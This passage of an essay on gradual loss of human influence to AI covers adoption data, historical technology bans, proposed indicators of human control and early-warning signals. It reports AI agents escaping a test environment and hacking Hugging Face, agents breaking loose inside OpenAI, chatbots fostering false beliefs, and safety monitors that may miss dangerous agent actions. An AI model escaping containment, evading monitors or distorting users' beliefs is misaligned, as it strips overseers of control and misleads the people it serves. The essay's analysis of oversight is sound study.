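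Workplace use has not risen steadily either. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports from the same tracker that 40.7% of workers used it in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, when it took up 6.3% of working hours. By August, adoption was back to about its November level, though summer holidays or chance could explain the dip. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do.

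These surveys could miss the delegation that matters most here, in which software makes decisions without a worker involved. They ask workers how much they use AI, so software that settled an insurer's claims overnight would add nothing to the reported hours. If the insurer then dismissed its clerks, they would drop out of the figures for employed people. Reported hours of use could therefore stay low while machines took over a growing share of decisions.

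Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was telling AI researchers to take the possibility seriously, though he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He noted that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

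Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will spread slowly, and gradual disempowerment could still happen, because it is slow by definition. A slow spread gives people time to respond, but also time to get used to each change. Institutions that are slow to adopt technology may also be slow to respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of delay is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. A labour ministry that moved as slowly might take decades to write rules for software that employers had already bought.

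Narayanan expects people to keep an important role. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicts that AI will do every task that someone can specify precisely, while people keep the rest, such as working out what to do next. That would preserve a good deal of human influence if people's decisions took effect, but the minister who decided to reopen the hospitals could not make it happen.

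### Technologies that societies gave up

Societies have sometimes declined to use an available technology. Whether they could do so with AI depends on how much they would lose, how many people or governments would have to agree, and how easily anyone could cheat.

Human reproductive cloning looked possible after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries banned it, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A secret clinic could be hard to find, since a cloned baby would look like any other. Even so, apparently nobody has cloned a baby, probably because there was so little to gain. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, a success rate few parents or doctors would accept, and countries don't fall behind others by forgoing cloning.

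Austria and Germany both gave up nuclear power despite the cost. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch on a plant they had already built. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and shut its last three reactors in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the policy was costing about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from replacement coal plants. So a rich democracy can give up something valuable for a long time. But each government could decide alone, nobody can hide a working reactor, and other fuels could replace the lost electricity. The technology also survived, because countries such as France and China kept their reactors.

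Japan's move away from guns, the most famous case of a society giving up a weapon, is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking until the country had largely gone back to the sword. Historians have objected that Japan never gave up guns. David Howell, for example, has shown that farmers kept many of them to scare off boar and deer. Guns mainly fell out of military use, and the Tokugawa had ended the wars they were used in.

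Japan's rulers therefore gave up little by letting military guns stagnate, and a single government could supervise the few towns that made them. They could not continue this policy after American warships arrived in 1853, and Japanese lords hurried to buy modern weapons. Until then the sea had protected Japan, as the mountains protected Erewhon, from armed rivals who would have forced it to improve its guns.

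The ban on biological weapons shows what can happen when cheating is easy. The United States renounced them in 1969 and lost little by doing so because it had nuclear weapons. Most major powers then joined a 1972 treaty that banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

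AI differs from all of these in how much people would lose by giving it up. Clinics would find fewer cancers and firms would pay more for routine work, and both would notice within months. Whether AI meets the other two conditions depends on what a government wants to restrain. Only a few companies train the most capable models, in data centres too large to hide, so limiting that work would be somewhat like limiting nuclear power. But inspectors would struggle to tell what was running inside a data centre, and anyone with a copy of an openly released model could keep using it.

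Restraining everyday delegation would be much harder, because it happens in millions of offices, where nobody thinks of it as breaking a rule. None of the four cases resembles this. The closest parallel may be the law that holds doctors responsible for their diagnoses, which limits delegation in one profession without banning a technology.

### Resistance in 2026

Opposition to AI has reached the US Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad through treaties and export controls.

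The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This describes a takeover but would miss a gradual loss of influence, which nobody has to plan. The second covers AI that matches or exceeds people's abilities across a broad range of tasks. If the bill's second definition were applied strictly and worldwide, it would prevent the full automation that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but narrower software could still take over much of the work of an insurance company or a ministry.

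*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including those from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. Competitive pressure may partly explain why people in the industry want rules, since a law would slow their rivals too.

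International agreement has been harder to reach. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It called for AI to be open, ethical and safe, but it was not binding and set no limits on what companies could build. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

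Public opinion gives politicians some room to act. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet most working-age Americans now use generative AI, evidently including many who worry about it. They might still vote for a rule that bound everyone, although the survey didn't measure what people would give up for one.

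None of this is a social singularity yet by Jedlička's standard, because neither the bill nor the Paris statement has changed the direction of companies' AI development. But people are organising against something they expect before it has happened to them, and the gradual scenarios mostly leave out this kind of resistance.

### How much difference resistance would make

Jedlička's critique is strongest against the claim that people will not notice or will not act. Some people have noticed, and some are acting while their work and votes still count. His point about differences between countries also weakens the claim that the loss would be irreversible. If one country kept its human dispatchers, radiologists and tax officials, others could learn from it how to restore their own. The loss would be worldwide only if every such country replaced these workers too.

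The critique is weaker against the argument about competition. A country can hold back from a technology only if it loses little by doing so, as with cloning, or has some protection from rivals, as Japan did for two centuries. Neither condition holds for AI in trade or war. Protest within one country doesn't change that unless it leads to binding agreements with others, and in Paris the United States refused to sign even a non-binding one.

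Resistance could also fail by aiming at the wrong thing. Voters angry about lost jobs might drop their opposition in return for a generous monthly payment, which would leave them better off but more dependent on the state. Protesters who blocked roads might prompt the automated policing in the feedback loop Kasirzadeh describes. Campaigners might even win a ban on superintelligence while ordinary software kept replacing the officials who could hear appeals.

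Winning modest rules early may therefore matter more than a revolt. A requirement that a named person decide each benefits appeal, with enough time to do it properly, could become as hard to change as the railway gauge. Unions, professions and voters can win such rules while employers and governments still need these groups. Hollywood's writers won their contract protections while studios still needed them, and it's not clear that they could win the same terms afterwards.

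## What do measurements of human influence show so far?

Unions and voters could better judge when to press for such rules if they knew whether human influence was already falling. Most of the numbers people quote about AI describe the machines rather than human influence. Governments publish regular figures for prices and unemployment, but nothing comparable for how much say people have in decisions that machines help make.

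### Why machine ability is a poor guide

In late 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of their models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company set limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out the later training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

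Loss might help companies slow down but be useless for tracking influence. A highly capable model takes no decisions away from people if nobody uses it. Even a crude program can do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme did little more than average people's annual incomes, yet it raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients before legal challenges ended it in 2019.

A high ability score doesn't even show that a model could take over an employee's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six models on real tasks from its own office in November 2026. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI ability.

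Researchers who study loss of control often watch the machines too. Chin and colleagues cite a list of seven indicators that includes scheming, deception and self-preservation. All seven could be zero in the country whose minister couldn't reopen the hospitals. Chin and colleagues prefer to start from what people want to keep doing. An indicator might then record how often a minister's lawful order takes effect.

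### What a good indicator needs

An indicator of human influence needs to change when people gain or lose the power to decide. Unlike Butler's count of people tending machines, the share of automated benefit refusals that officials reverse on appeal meets this requirement, because in each reversal a person overrules a machine.

That share would still mean little without a baseline. If officials reverse 4% of automated refusals, that rate has to be compared with how often they used to reverse refusals by clerks. An office that never recorded the earlier rate can't find it out after the clerks have gone. The data also have to be collected regularly, because a single survey can catch an unusual month. August 2026, when American workers' use of generative AI dipped, may have been one.

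Gaming is harder to prevent, since companies and ministries would report most of these figures about themselves. Suppose a bank had to show that its staff overruled 5% of automated loan decisions. It could meet the target by telling staff to reverse trivial ones. Some quantities are easier to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But computing power is only loosely related to human control, and the measures most closely related to control, such as how carefully a supervisor reads a recommendation, are among the hardest to verify.

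Kulveit and colleagues proposed several indicators, which EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* summarises. The indicators would track what share of economic output comes from AI, how much AI contributes to companies' biggest decisions, what share of culture it produces, and how much governments and courts use it. The researchers did not specify what level of any indicator should prompt a government to act. The table lists some candidate indicators, including a few of theirs.

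| Area | Indicator | What it shows | What it misses | Regular public data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Labour's share of income | How much of the economy's income people earn by working | Who makes the decisions; income from shares and pensions | Yes |
| Work | How often staff override machine recommendations | Whether people still use their authority | Whether the machine improved or the staff stopped checking | No |
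| The state | Share of decisions that machines initiate and no official reviews | How much a government does without its officials | How much each decision matters | No |
| The state | Share of tax that comes from wages | How far a government needs its people's work | Whether voters can change policy | Yes, in most rich countries |
| Culture | Share of new text, music and video that machines make | How much of the supply people still create | Who chooses what people see, and whether they believe it | Scattered estimates |
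| Personal decisions | Share of chatbot conversations in which users hand over their judgment | How far individuals defer to one product | Firms and ministries | One large study |
| AI development | Share of AI research that AI leads | How much of the next AI people still build themselves | Who sets the goals | One company, since 2026 |
| Any | Time to stop a system, and how long work continues without it | Whether people can take a task back | Whether they would choose to | Rarely |

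### When people stop overruling machines

The override rate looks like the most direct measure in the table, but it can fall for opposite reasons. Suppose a hospital's software recommends a treatment for each patient, and doctors reject the recommendations they think are wrong. If they never reject a good one, then:

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of errors that doctors catch

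Suppose software that recommends treatments is wrong 10% of the time at first, and doctors catch 80% of its errors, so they override it in 8% of cases. Five years later they override it in 1.6%. The software may have improved until only 2% of its recommendations were wrong, while doctors still caught 80% of the errors (0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016). Or it may still be wrong 10% of the time, while tired doctors catch only 16% of the errors (0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016). In the first case 0.4% of patients get the wrong treatment, and in the second 8.4% do.

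The hospital could tell these cases apart by planting errors. Some airport X-ray machines already insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. The hospital could do the same with invented patients. The result would show how many errors doctors catch, whatever the quality of the software.

Such tests matter more as supervision becomes a larger part of people's jobs. According to EconoTimes, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies for an April 2026 report. In the uses of AI it examined, workers spent more effort supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued that people who repeatedly have to approve an AI agent's actions may pay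 less attention to each one. A company could then report that a person approved every action, even if nobody had given most of them much thought.

Counting the decisions that machines initiate has another weakness, because decisions differ so much in importance. Shu and Wei suggest a way to weight them. They measure a system's control by multiplying four quantities:

control = *λ* × *ι* × *ρ* × *φ*

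Here *λ* is how many decisions the system makes in a given time, *ι* is how much each one matters, and *ρ* is how many places it takes effect in. The last factor, *φ*, is the share of decisions that can take effect without anyone outside the system having a real chance to reverse them.

Suppose a shop's software grants 10,000 refunds of $20 each day, and nobody reviews them. With *ρ* and *φ* both equal to 1, its control comes to $200,000 a day. A bank's software proposes ten $1 million loans a day, and loan officers properly review eight of them, so *φ* is 0.2 and its control comes to $2 million a day. The bank's software has ten times as much control, though it makes a thousandth as many decisions. Shu and Wei give no data, and many decisions have no price, so nobody can say how many refunds equal one child custody ruling. But *φ* could be measured on its own by checking a sample of decisions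 in one office, and it may be the best single measure of subordination.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers have measured people's personal decisions in more detail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

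They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't truly hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen, in three forms:

- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example if Claude confirms that her colleagues are secretly following her.
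- *Value judgment distortion potential*: she hands a moral judgment to Claude, perhaps by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion potential*: she lets Claude make or carry out a decision that involves her values, such as writing a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

Claude models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. In tests, the larger model came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time. That standard is loose, because a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level of every rating except severe.

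Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two forms were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least one of the three forms at a moderate or severe level, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

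Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some then canceled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

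The evidence of a rise over time comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase took several months, so their release can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, since the rates also rose within those topics.

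A change in who rates conversations might explain some of the rise. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 20 are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If Claude improves and the complaints fall to 100, the same 20 worrying conversations go from 2% of the sample to 3.3%, although nobody has become more deferential. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or they may have begun to hand over more of their judgment. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to any single cause.

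Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. People may just like direct answers, and someone who asks for advice and takes it hasn't necessarily lost anything. But a company that trained its models to win approval could end up encouraging deference. When the researchers tested a scoring model of the kind used in such training on 360 prompts, it didn't encourage disempowering answers much, but it didn't discourage them either. Users who regretted sending messages Claude had written for them gave low ratings, while those who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of disempowerment, because people who are badly misled may still be pleased.

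None of this measures humanity's influence. By the study's definition, a prisoner can be fully empowered if she sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values. So could the minister who tried to reopen the hospitals, because she knew what she wanted and ordered it, even though it didn't happen. Conversely, a man who lets Claude write all his love letters might count as disempowered in a country where people still run every ministry. The screening step also removed purely technical conversations, where machines take over much of the work.

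The two kinds of loss could still be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before machines outcompete people altogether. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI proposes, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still hold every job. Researchers would have to follow teams at work to find out whether this happens, which they can't do by studying single conversations.

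### Who builds the next AI?

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives the most detailed figures on AI development. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" work if it did most of it while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

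According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Anthropic therefore used its own product to measure how much of the company's work that product does, although outsiders could repeat the exercise with human graders.

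A rise this steep could partly reflect how the scale works. If Claude was already doing nearly enough of many tasks in February to count as leading them, a modest improvement would have pushed them all past the threshold at about the same time. Some of the work may also be new. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a study of the company's staff, reports that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. If people did 100 tasks as before and Claude led another 35 that nobody would have attempted, Claude would lead 26% of the total without having taken over any of the original 100.

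But other evidence suggests people are struggling to keep up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The same staff study found that the average number of actions Claude took in a row without human input had grown from 9.8 to 21.2. The extra actions may be routine, such as opening files, but longer runs give people fewer natural points to step in.

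METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that it was AI's help with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

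Readers can't fully check METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An inspection like this still provides better evidence than a company's questionnaire. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

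Anthropic's figures on oversight bear more directly on control. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened each action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked at least 21,000. The low rate may mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of the dangerous actions they try. As with the doctors, the only way to find out would be to plant errors and count how many are caught.

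Anthropic has delegated much of the work to agents and most of the checking afterward to other software. Each week this software flags about 100,000 transcripts and passes about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, to people, according to IT之家. Good ranking lets people spend their time on the cases that need them, but if the software consistently misses some kind of problem, nobody may ever read the transcripts that would reveal it.

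### Jobs and labour's share of income

Most rich countries publish monthly employment figures, but it is hard to tell from them how many jobs AI has replaced. One method is to compare the current number of jobs with an older trend. The result depends on how long that trend would have continued without AI.

A shortfall could also have other causes, such as the steep rise in American interest rates in 2022 and 2023, or the fact that many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Even so, employers who expect to automate a job may leave it empty when someone retires, and nobody protests when a firm doesn't advertise a post. Fewer beginners would then learn the work, which could make it harder for people to take it back.

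Labour's share of income is easier to track, and it has fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. In Restrepo's model, the share declines in this way over a long period as machines take over work. But much of the fall happened in the 2000s, before language models existed, and economists have attributed it to foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The share also moves with the business cycle, because profits tend to change faster than wages. Autor and Kausik found that wages can rise while the share falls.

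Employment and labour's share of income measure influence only indirectly. A country could have few white-collar jobs and a low labour share while its voters still controlled the government. But both relate to the leverage that people get from being needed, so a government that expected its citizens to lose that leverage would have good reason to track both measures.

### Stopping a machine

If an AI company timed a shutdown and found that all its agents halted within 30 seconds of the order, it would at least know that its switch worked and was fast.

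But the 30 seconds would start only when someone gave the order to stop. The bottle factory owner in Wiener's example could also have stopped his machines in seconds, but he learned months too late that he should have. Anthropic's agents together made at least 370 decisions a second in August, so they would make about 11,000 more during a 30-second shutdown. If people took a day to notice a problem, the agents would have made over 30 million decisions by then.

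How long work can continue after a machine stops is a better measure of dependence than how quickly the machine stops. If an AI company stopped one of its research jobs, few people outside the company would notice. A hospital's scheduling system might stop just as quickly, but patients would be waiting in corridors within the hour. A realistic test of dependence would start without warning, include the time people took to notice the stoppage and decide what to do, and last long enough for the backlog to show.

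### What nobody counts

The fall in labour's share of American income is well established, but how much AI contributed to it is not. Claude clearly does far more of Anthropic's research than it did at the start of 2026, though human graders might not arrive at exactly 26%. The rise in worrying conversations is less certain, because the data come from users who chose to leave a rating. Even if all these findings are correct, they don't show whether people's power over their societies has changed.

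The most useful numbers are missing. No government regularly publishes how many decisions on benefits, loans or hiring take effect without a person's review, or how many planted errors its supervisors catch. Nobody tracks how often the owners of automated funds overrule them and what it costs when they do, or how long hospitals, banks and power grids could run without AI. The closest regular data on delegation come from a company, Anthropic, whose Economic Index report (2026) includes a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude. The measure covers only Claude and relies on Claude's own answers to questions about the transcripts.

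Existing methods would be enough to collect these numbers. Statistical offices already survey firms every month and could add a few questions about decisions that nobody reviewed. Bank regulators already make banks show how they would cope with a crisis, and could also ask for the results of a week's drill without AI. Recording the baseline is urgent, because a benefits office can measure how often its clerks change one another's decisions only while it still employs them.

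## Could a warning come early enough to act on?

Recording a baseline helps only if people still have time to respond when the figures move away from it. Counting from the start of the trend, a warning comes early enough if:

time to detect the trend + time to agree on its meaning + time to act < time left before the point of no return

Wiener's driver fails this test within seconds by braking too late, but a society can spend years on each stage. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. Governments signed a treaty to limit them in 1987, and rich countries had almost stopped making them by 1996. Twenty-two years is fast for a global problem, and it helped that only a few companies made CFCs.

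### Thirty years on the market-share curve

Limiting delegation in millions of offices would probably take longer. Suppose it takes 30 years: five to detect the trend, 15 to agree on what it means and ten to act. Suppose also that machine-run firms start with 1% of a market, and that the point of no return comes when they reach half of it. The earlier formula for market share then gives the latest time the 30 years can begin.

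| Extra growth per year (*s*) | Years from 1% to half | Share when the 30 years must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 230 | 35% |
| 5% | 92 | 18% |
| 20% | 23 | 0.25% |

If machines have an advantage of 2% a year, people could wait until machines held about a third of the market and still respond in time. With an advantage of 20%, the machines' share rises from 1% to half in 23 years, so a 30-year response would finish seven years too late even if it began at 1%.

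Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and its position affects whether a response could finish in time. If it came at 90% of the market, the fast rise would take 34 years to get there, and a response that began at 1% would finish four years before that point.

### Seeing the trend while it is small

A share that grows from 1% to 2% looks like nothing on an ordinary graph. The logarithm of the odds shows the trend much better, because it rises in a straight line from the start:

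ln(odds) = *st* − 4.6

On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%, and takes just as long. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he hadn't fully appreciated a similar point in his own predictions. When progress is steady on a log curve, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

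Suppose a statistical office samples 10,000 sales a year and records how many came from machine-run firms. When the share is near 1%, chance typically moves the result by about a tenth of a percentage point, so a rise to 1.5% would stand out. With a 20% advantage, the share reaches 1.5% in two years, which leaves 21 years before machine-run firms make half of all sales. With a 2% advantage, it takes 20 years and leaves about 210. The rise is therefore fairly easy to detect in both cases, but people still need 25 years to agree and act, which is four more than they have in the fast case.

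The line stays straight only if the advantage stays the same. Machine-run firms might win the customers who care most about price and then stall at 5%. At 1.5%, nobody could tell a trend that will stall from one that won't, so people who accept the same figures could still disagree about whether the trend will continue.

### Easy to change or easy to foresee

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital that buys scheduling software could cancel the contract in the first month, but it would have no reason to yet. Ten years later, the software might also order the drugs and assign the surgeons, and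 the staff who used to do this might have left.

Collingridge's dilemma is less severe when people have some idea of what to look for, and writers have described this danger since Butler did in 1863. But a hospital manager can't tell from Butler's warning which contract will matter, because a general fear of dependence applies as much to a better coffee machine as to scheduling software.

### Getting used to less

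People may also lose track of what they started with. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of scientists in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses only from there. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues later interviewed three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, who had never seen the other species plentiful.

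Gradual change is harder to notice in an office than in a fishing village because people stay for less time. Suppose the number of benefit appeals that humans hear falls by 3% a year. An official who stays for five years sees a drop of 14%, which she might put down to a quiet spell. Over 25 years the drop is 53%, but each of five successive officials has seen only part of it. Written records would show the whole decline if someone compared the latest figure with the oldest as well as with last year's.

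### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that no event will ever serve as an agreed alarm for the arrival of AGI. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which students completed a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in such groups fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire.

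On this view, a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody loses face by leaving. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that experts couldn't explain away. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later.

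One warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). But the week Axios published *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

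Others didn't see the attack as a warning at all. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some readers called it a marketing stunt, or said it didn't matter because software has no intentions. In October, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that the agents had simply followed a logical path to an outside server. Even critics who agreed that the agents had behaved badly objected to how others described it. Marcus (2026) attacked a viral summary that used the phrase "secret AI civilizations" in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

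So far this is what Yudkowsky predicted. But in September researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and public concern spread further than almost anyone expected. Earlier resignations by researchers had little effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent breakthroughs had prepared people to listen.

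A resignation is much weaker evidence of danger than a break-in, just as an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. But the resignation may have made fear of AI respectable when the break-in hadn't. That counts against Yudkowsky's flat claim that there will be no alarm, though this alarm didn't produce agreement. It also came from a different danger, since Lambert reports that the fear that reached the public was of mass extinction. A gradual loss of influence may never produce a break-in or a dramatic resignation. For example, an official who quits because her office now approves whatever the software proposes is unlikely to make the news.

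People can also learn about an event late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company didn't give even a partial account until the end of July. If insiders can take two months to disclose something as conspicuous as an escape, a slow decline in how carefully staff check the machines could stay private for years.

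### When machines read the gauges

Governments could reasonably ask AI to watch for warnings that people would miss, because AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a tournament in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

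But these tournaments ask questions whose answers are soon known, such as who will win an election. A government worried about its influence needs answers to conditional questions, for example whether voters could still change benefits policy in 2045 if the ministry dismissed its last caseworkers. Nobody could score a forecast on that question until 2045, or ever if the ministry kept its caseworkers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things that AI has yet to show it can do.

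Shared mistakes are another problem. Suppose a model that reviews benefit refusals misses one wrongful refusal in ten. Adding an independent reviewer who also misses one in ten would reduce that to one in a hundred. A second copy of the same model would tend to miss the same cases, so the rate would stay close to one in ten. If that model also compiled the ministry's statistics and forecast its future, the reviews, statistics and forecasts might agree and all be wrong. Officials could guard against this by grading a small random sample themselves, as long as they kept enough skill to do it well.

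### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems show warning signs before they change abruptly. A clear lake can absorb a lot of fertiliser before it suddenly turns murky. A healthy lake clears soon after a storm stirs up the mud, but near the threshold a similar storm leaves it cloudy for much longer. Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought together evidence of this effect, called *critical slowing down*, in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), and suggested looking for it in climates, ecosystems and financial markets.

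In the simplest case, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate *λ*:

disturbance after time *t* = initial disturbance × *e*^(−*λt*)

If a disturbance fades at rate *λ*, half of it is gone after 0.69/*λ*. When *λ* falls from 1 to 0.1 a year, that time grows from about eight months to almost seven years. Because old disturbances linger, the correlation between successive years' figures also rises, from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers can look for that rise without waiting for a big shock.

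The same thing happens in the model of human capability by Park and colleagues. Near full capability, a small rise in delegation dies away at the rate *γ*(1 − *K*), where *K* is machine ability relative to human ability. Recovery takes 3.3 times as long at their collapse threshold, *K* of about 0.85, as it does at 0.5, and that slowdown might be detectable in a long record. Between 0.80 and 0.85, recovery time grows by only a third, so a country that began measuring late could easily miss the change.

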